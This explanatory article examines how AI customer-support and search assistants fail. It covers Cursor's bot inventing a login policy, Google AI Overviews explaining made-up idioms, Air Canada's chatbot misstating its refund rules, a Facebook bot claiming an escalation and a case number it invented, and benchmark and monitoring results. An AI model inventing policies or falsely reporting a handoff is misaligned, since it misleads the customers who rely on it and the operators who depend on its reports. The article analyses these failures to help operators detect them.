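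In the 2026 comparison, none of the language models called an unlisted tool in any setting. Three of them sometimes used arguments that the tool didn't have, and at least 5.5% of each model's calls contained an invented value. For models like these, a developer would catch more errors by checking where each value in a call came from than by checking tool names.

### Declining with a reason

Many products divide work among several agents. A coordinating agent receives the request and passes it to a *sub-agent*, which has its own short list of tools. A request can then be out of scope for the sub-agent but not for the whole product.

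A method called EARS deals with this by having a sub-agent say why it cannot serve a request, so that the request can go somewhere more suitable. For example, if the airline has separate sub-agents for bookings and luggage, the coordinator might send the question about the suitcase to the booking agent. The coordinator may pass a bare refusal on to the passenger, but if the booking agent replies that it has no tool for tracking luggage, the coordinator can try the luggage agent.

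The coordinator should act differently when an agent gives another reason. If the luggage agent reports that it needs the number on the tag, the coordinator should ask the passenger for it, because sending the request to a third agent would not help. If the luggage agent reports that its tool covers only the airline's own flights, and the passenger flew with a partner airline, the coordinator should direct the passenger to that airline.

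This works only if the sub-agent gives the right reason for declining. In RefusalBench, models often gave missing information as the reason when something else was wrong. A coordinator that relied on such a reason would ask the passenger for details that didn't help. The sub-agent also has to decline. If the booking agent instead checks the flight's status and reports that the suitcase has arrived, the coordinator has no reason to ask the luggage agent.

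## Public failures of support and search assistants

Researchers testing a model know which documents and tools it had, but when a deployed assistant fails in public, outsiders usually see only a screenshot of its reply and perhaps a company statement. They often can't tell from these whether the assistant lacked the answer or had it and got it wrong. People also share the funniest and most costly failures, so public incidents are poor evidence of how often assistants fail.

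### Cursor's login policy

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a coding assistant from Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. When they asked customer support about it, they received an email signed "Sam" saying that this was intended. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sam was an AI bot, and Cursor had no such policy, as Goldman reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025).

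The story spread among developers, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Fisher's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (2025) reports that Cursor replied on Reddit about three hours after a user complained there. Co-founder Michael Truell blamed an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was checking whether a recent change to login security had caused the logouts. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which quotes The Register, adds that Cursor refunded the user, fixed the bug and began labelling AI-written email replies.

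When users asked why they were being logged out, Cursor apparently didn't know yet, so its support bot probably had no document that answered the question. Cursor hasn't said which documents the bot had. If one of them allowed customers to use several machines, the bot also contradicted that document, and part of the failure was an ordinary error.

The invented rule was a plausible wrong answer, like those in SQuAD 2.0. Many subscriptions limit devices, and such a limit would explain these logouts. The bot would have done better to say that the cause was unknown and pass the report to an engineer. Customers can now see from the new label that a machine wrote the reply, which may make them more sceptical, but the bot can still invent another rule.

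### Idioms that nobody uses

In the same month, people found that they could type a made-up phrase into Google, add the word "meaning" and get an explanation from AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes above the search results. The best-known example was "You can't lick a badger twice", which an Overview said meant that you can't trick someone a second time. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* reports that, for "You can't golf without a fish", the Overview suggested that a golf ball "might be seen as a 'fish' due to its shape". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane", and the Overview explained it as a saying about harmless people being unable to stop a destructive event.

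Apart from the fish, these interpretations are sensible, and a person would probably guess much the same. The mistake was to treat the phrases as established sayings. Because the searches rested on that false premise, a useful reply would first make clear that nobody seems to use the phrase. It could then offer an interpretation, clearly marked as a guess.

More of the evidence is public here than in the Cursor case, because Google's AI Overviews cite web pages. Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* describes a search for "milk the thunder meaning". The Overview cited an article on English phrases that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk" but didn't contain "milk the thunder". The search had found near matches, as it did when a question about the song "Angel of My Life" led to an article about Billy Joel. A later search for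 "milk the thunder" produced entirely different sources.

Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) notes that the results page also showed no results for the exact phrase. Google's search therefore produced strong evidence that the phrase was new, but Google hasn't said whether the language model received that information.

Google told Android Authority that for "nonsensical" and "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available. It called searches with little relevant material "data voids" and said it had limited how often Overviews appear for them. Leaving out the summary is a form of abstention that gives the user ordinary links but no correction of the false premise. The famous examples make it hard to tell whether the change worked, because the badger phrase stopped being a data void once news sites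 wrote about it. A tester needs a fresh phrase each time, as Willison had.

These searches were deliberate traps, so they don't show how reliable Overviews are in ordinary use. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) reports that the start-up Oumi analysed this for the *New York Times* and found Overviews accurate about 90% of the time. Google disputes the finding. The article also reports that Google handles over five trillion searches a year. If one search in ten produced an Overview, a 10% error rate would mean about 50 billion wrong Overviews a year.

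### Air Canada's bereavement fares

The Air Canada case has the best public record of the three because British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal published its reasons in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel.

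Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The decision doesn't record whether the airline made the update. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay CA$812.02, including CA$650.88 in damages.

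The question put to Air Canada's chatbot had a published answer, so the right response was to give it, and abstaining would have been second best. An executive quoted in Goldman's article correctly says the chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist, but that description makes the case sound more like Cursor's than it was. Anyone who compared the chatbot's reply with the page it linked to could have found the error before a customer did.

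The cause remains unknown because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and the reply may have been fixed text written by an employee. In that case, the fix was to edit the text, and a confidence threshold would not have helped. If the chatbot generated its replies, it may not have had access to the page it linked to. The question would then have been unanswerable from the chatbot's evidence, although the airline had published the answer.

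Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a German court's rejection of a similar defence in June 2026. Google's AI Overviews had linked two Munich publishers to scams, a connection found in none of the cited sources. Google argued that users could check those sources, but the court held it directly liable. *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (TechCentral, 2026) reports that Google will challenge the judgment and maintains that the case concerns isolated errors.

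### A price rise that was a typo

In July 2026, Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription, emailed a customer that the price would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24, more than double the price per roll. The 24 was a typo for 48. When the customer questioned the increase, the company's AI support agent apologised for the "unclear messaging" but confirmed the wrong price. The company then shut the agent down, sent a correction and said it had fixed the root cause, according to *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026).

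The customer's question rested on a false premise that the company had supplied. The company hasn't described what evidence the agent had, so it is unclear whether the agent could have noticed. If it had access to the price list, it made an ordinary error on an answerable question. If it had only the faulty email, it repeated the false information it was given, like the models that answered "Anne Archer" from Setiawan's altered passage. In that case, an instruction to abstain would not have helped, but a rule that sends any disputed price to a person might have.

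Some incidents are even less well documented. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal article, discusses a British shop whose chatbot granted an unauthorised 80% discount, but the story comes from a single post on a Reddit forum for legal advice.

### Seventeen models on 500 support scenarios

Nobody outside these companies knows how many conversations their assistants handled well, so a developer who wants a failure rate has to rely on tests. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 500 simulated support conversations.

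Researchers at Dialpad, a business communications company, used a language model to extract common procedures, which they call "skills", from about 350,000 real support transcripts. Experts approved 80 of them. Each skill is a written procedure with tools and limits. In one example, the agent helps a customer reschedule an appointment. It must verify the caller's identity before revealing any details, must not promise a precise arrival time, and should offer to transfer the customer to a person for unsupported requests such as a cancellation. In the test, one language model plays the customer, and another simulates the tools' responses.

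A program checks that the agent called every required tool, recovered from any call to an unavailable tool and ended the conversation. Five language models then judge each conversation separately. To pass, an agent must resolve the request, transfer it appropriately or correctly explain that it is out of scope. It must also score at least 4 out of 5 for following the procedure and for respecting limits, and must not claim to have done something it didn't do. The table shows six of the models tested.

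| Model | Passed the program's checks | Passed overall, average of five judges | Following the procedure (1–5) | Respecting limits (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 45.0% | 3.51 | 4.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 35.9% | 3.23 | 4.60 |
| GPT-5 | 78.0% | 25.0% | 2.86 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 21.6% | 2.66 | 4.10 |
| Ministral 8B | 86.8% | 10.8% | 2.17 | 3.96 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.0% | 2.5% | 1.38 | 3.44 |

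Even the best model failed more than half of the conversations. GPT-5.5 had handled every scenario successfully when the researchers built the benchmark, so the scenarios weren't impossible. But the researchers minimised the models' reasoning where they could and left GPT-5.5 out of the evaluation, so the best current agents may do better.

The models scored much higher on respecting limits than on following procedures, and Laskar and colleagues conclude that outright policy violations were comparatively rare. The real difference is probably smaller, though, because judges had to give a 5 for respecting limits whenever a scenario didn't test any.

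The score for limits also covers different failures from those in the public incidents. It measures whether an agent refuses forbidden requests, protects private data and verifies identity. Cursor's bot could have done all of this and still invented its login rule. The check for false claims might also miss the rule, since it covers only actions the agent claims to have taken, such as cancelling a booking. A judge might still mark the agent down for not following the procedure.

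Declining is correct in some of the benchmark's conversations but not all, so an agent that declines too often scores lower. This is an advantage over tests in which every request lacks something needed to fulfil it. However, the main results combine all outcomes into one pass rate, so they don't show how well the models recognised out-of-scope requests.

The pass rates also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% of conversations according to GPT-5.5 and 58.6% according to Gemma 4 31B. On average, two judges agreed on 84.2% of verdicts, but much of this agreement could be chance. If two judges each passed a random 20% of conversations, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

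$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Agreement between pairs of judges averaged a kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers call this moderate. They had no human verdicts to show which judge was right, but the ranking of the models was broadly stable, and GPT-5.4 came first under all five judges.

### What an operator can see after release

Once an assistant is in use, its operator no longer has a list of right answers. Fallback replies are the easiest thing to count, because the system can log them automatically. But a confident wrong answer isn't logged as a fallback, so the count can fall while the assistant gets worse.

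Suppose the airline's assistant receives 10,000 questions a month, and the airline's pages don't answer 500 of them. An update then makes the assistant more likely to answer.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions that get a fallback | 300 | 200 |
| Unanswerable questions that get an invented answer | 200 | 300 |
| Answerable questions that get a fallback | 100 | 50 |
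| Fallbacks in the log | 400 | 250 |

The assistant now gives 50 fewer customers a needless fallback, which makes it more helpful to them, but it also invents 100 more answers. The log doesn't separate these two effects, so the operator sees 38% fewer fallbacks and may conclude that the assistant has simply become more helpful.

Counting handoffs to human staff has the same weakness, because an assistant can invent an answer instead of handing the customer over. Mitchell criticises companies for prioritising "customer containment", or keeping customers away from human staff, and the chatbot's conversation with Moffatt would have counted as a success by that standard.

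An assistant may also claim a handoff that never happened. In April 2026, KIRO 7, a television station in Washington state, reported on Daniel Fisk Bennett, who needed to change the name of his Facebook page to his legal name. He spent days asking Facebook's support bot for help and then for a person. According to Mitchell, the bot told him it was escalating the case and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had misled him, it replied that it had made the number up.

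The request was probably out of scope for the bot, which seems to have had no way to change the name or reach a person. The bot's confession is weak evidence by itself, because Bennett's question suggested the answer and a model that invents tickets could have invented the confession too. Facebook could find out whether the ticket existed by searching its ticket system for the case number. Any operator can automatically check whether each promised handoff has a matching ticket. Laskar and colleagues' judges might miss a false promise to transfer a customer, since they treat an announced transfer as ordinary conversation unless the agent has a tool for it.

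A real handoff to a person doesn't guarantee a right answer either. Moffatt also phoned Air Canada on the day of the chat, and a representative quoted a fare of about $380 each way. The tribunal found no evidence that the representative mentioned whether Moffatt could apply for that fare after travelling. A person who takes over a case should see what the assistant told the customer, so they can correct any errors.

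Complaints reveal confident wrong answers only after a customer discovers the error. Cursor's users discovered it quickly because developers discussed their experiences in public. Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's reply almost three months after the conversation. A Cursor customer who believed the bot about the device limit and cancelled without complaining would have appeared in the company's records as a lost subscription, with nothing to connect it to the bot.

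The remaining option is to read a random sample of transcripts, including those that ended without a fallback or a complaint. The sample has to be large if errors are rare. If a share $r$ of conversations contains an invented answer, the chance that a sample of $n$ conversations contains none is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If an error occurs in one conversation per thousand, a sample of 200 conversations would miss it 82% of the time. The operator would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. It makes sense to sample more heavily where errors are expensive, such as in conversations about refunds, but the operator then has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

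Reviewers also need the evidence the assistant had. The error in Air Canada's reply is apparent only when someone opens the linked page. The sources for "milk the thunder" changed between searches, so an operator can't reliably reconstruct them later and should store the retrieved passages with each answer.

A language model can review far more transcripts than people can, but Laskar and colleagues warn that an operator who relies on one to judge live quality will miss the failures it misses. In their test, replacing GPT-5.5 with Gemma as the judge would have raised GPT-5.4's apparent pass rate by almost 25 points without any change in its conversations. An operator can guard against this by having people grade a fixed set of transcripts and comparing every new judge's grades with theirs.
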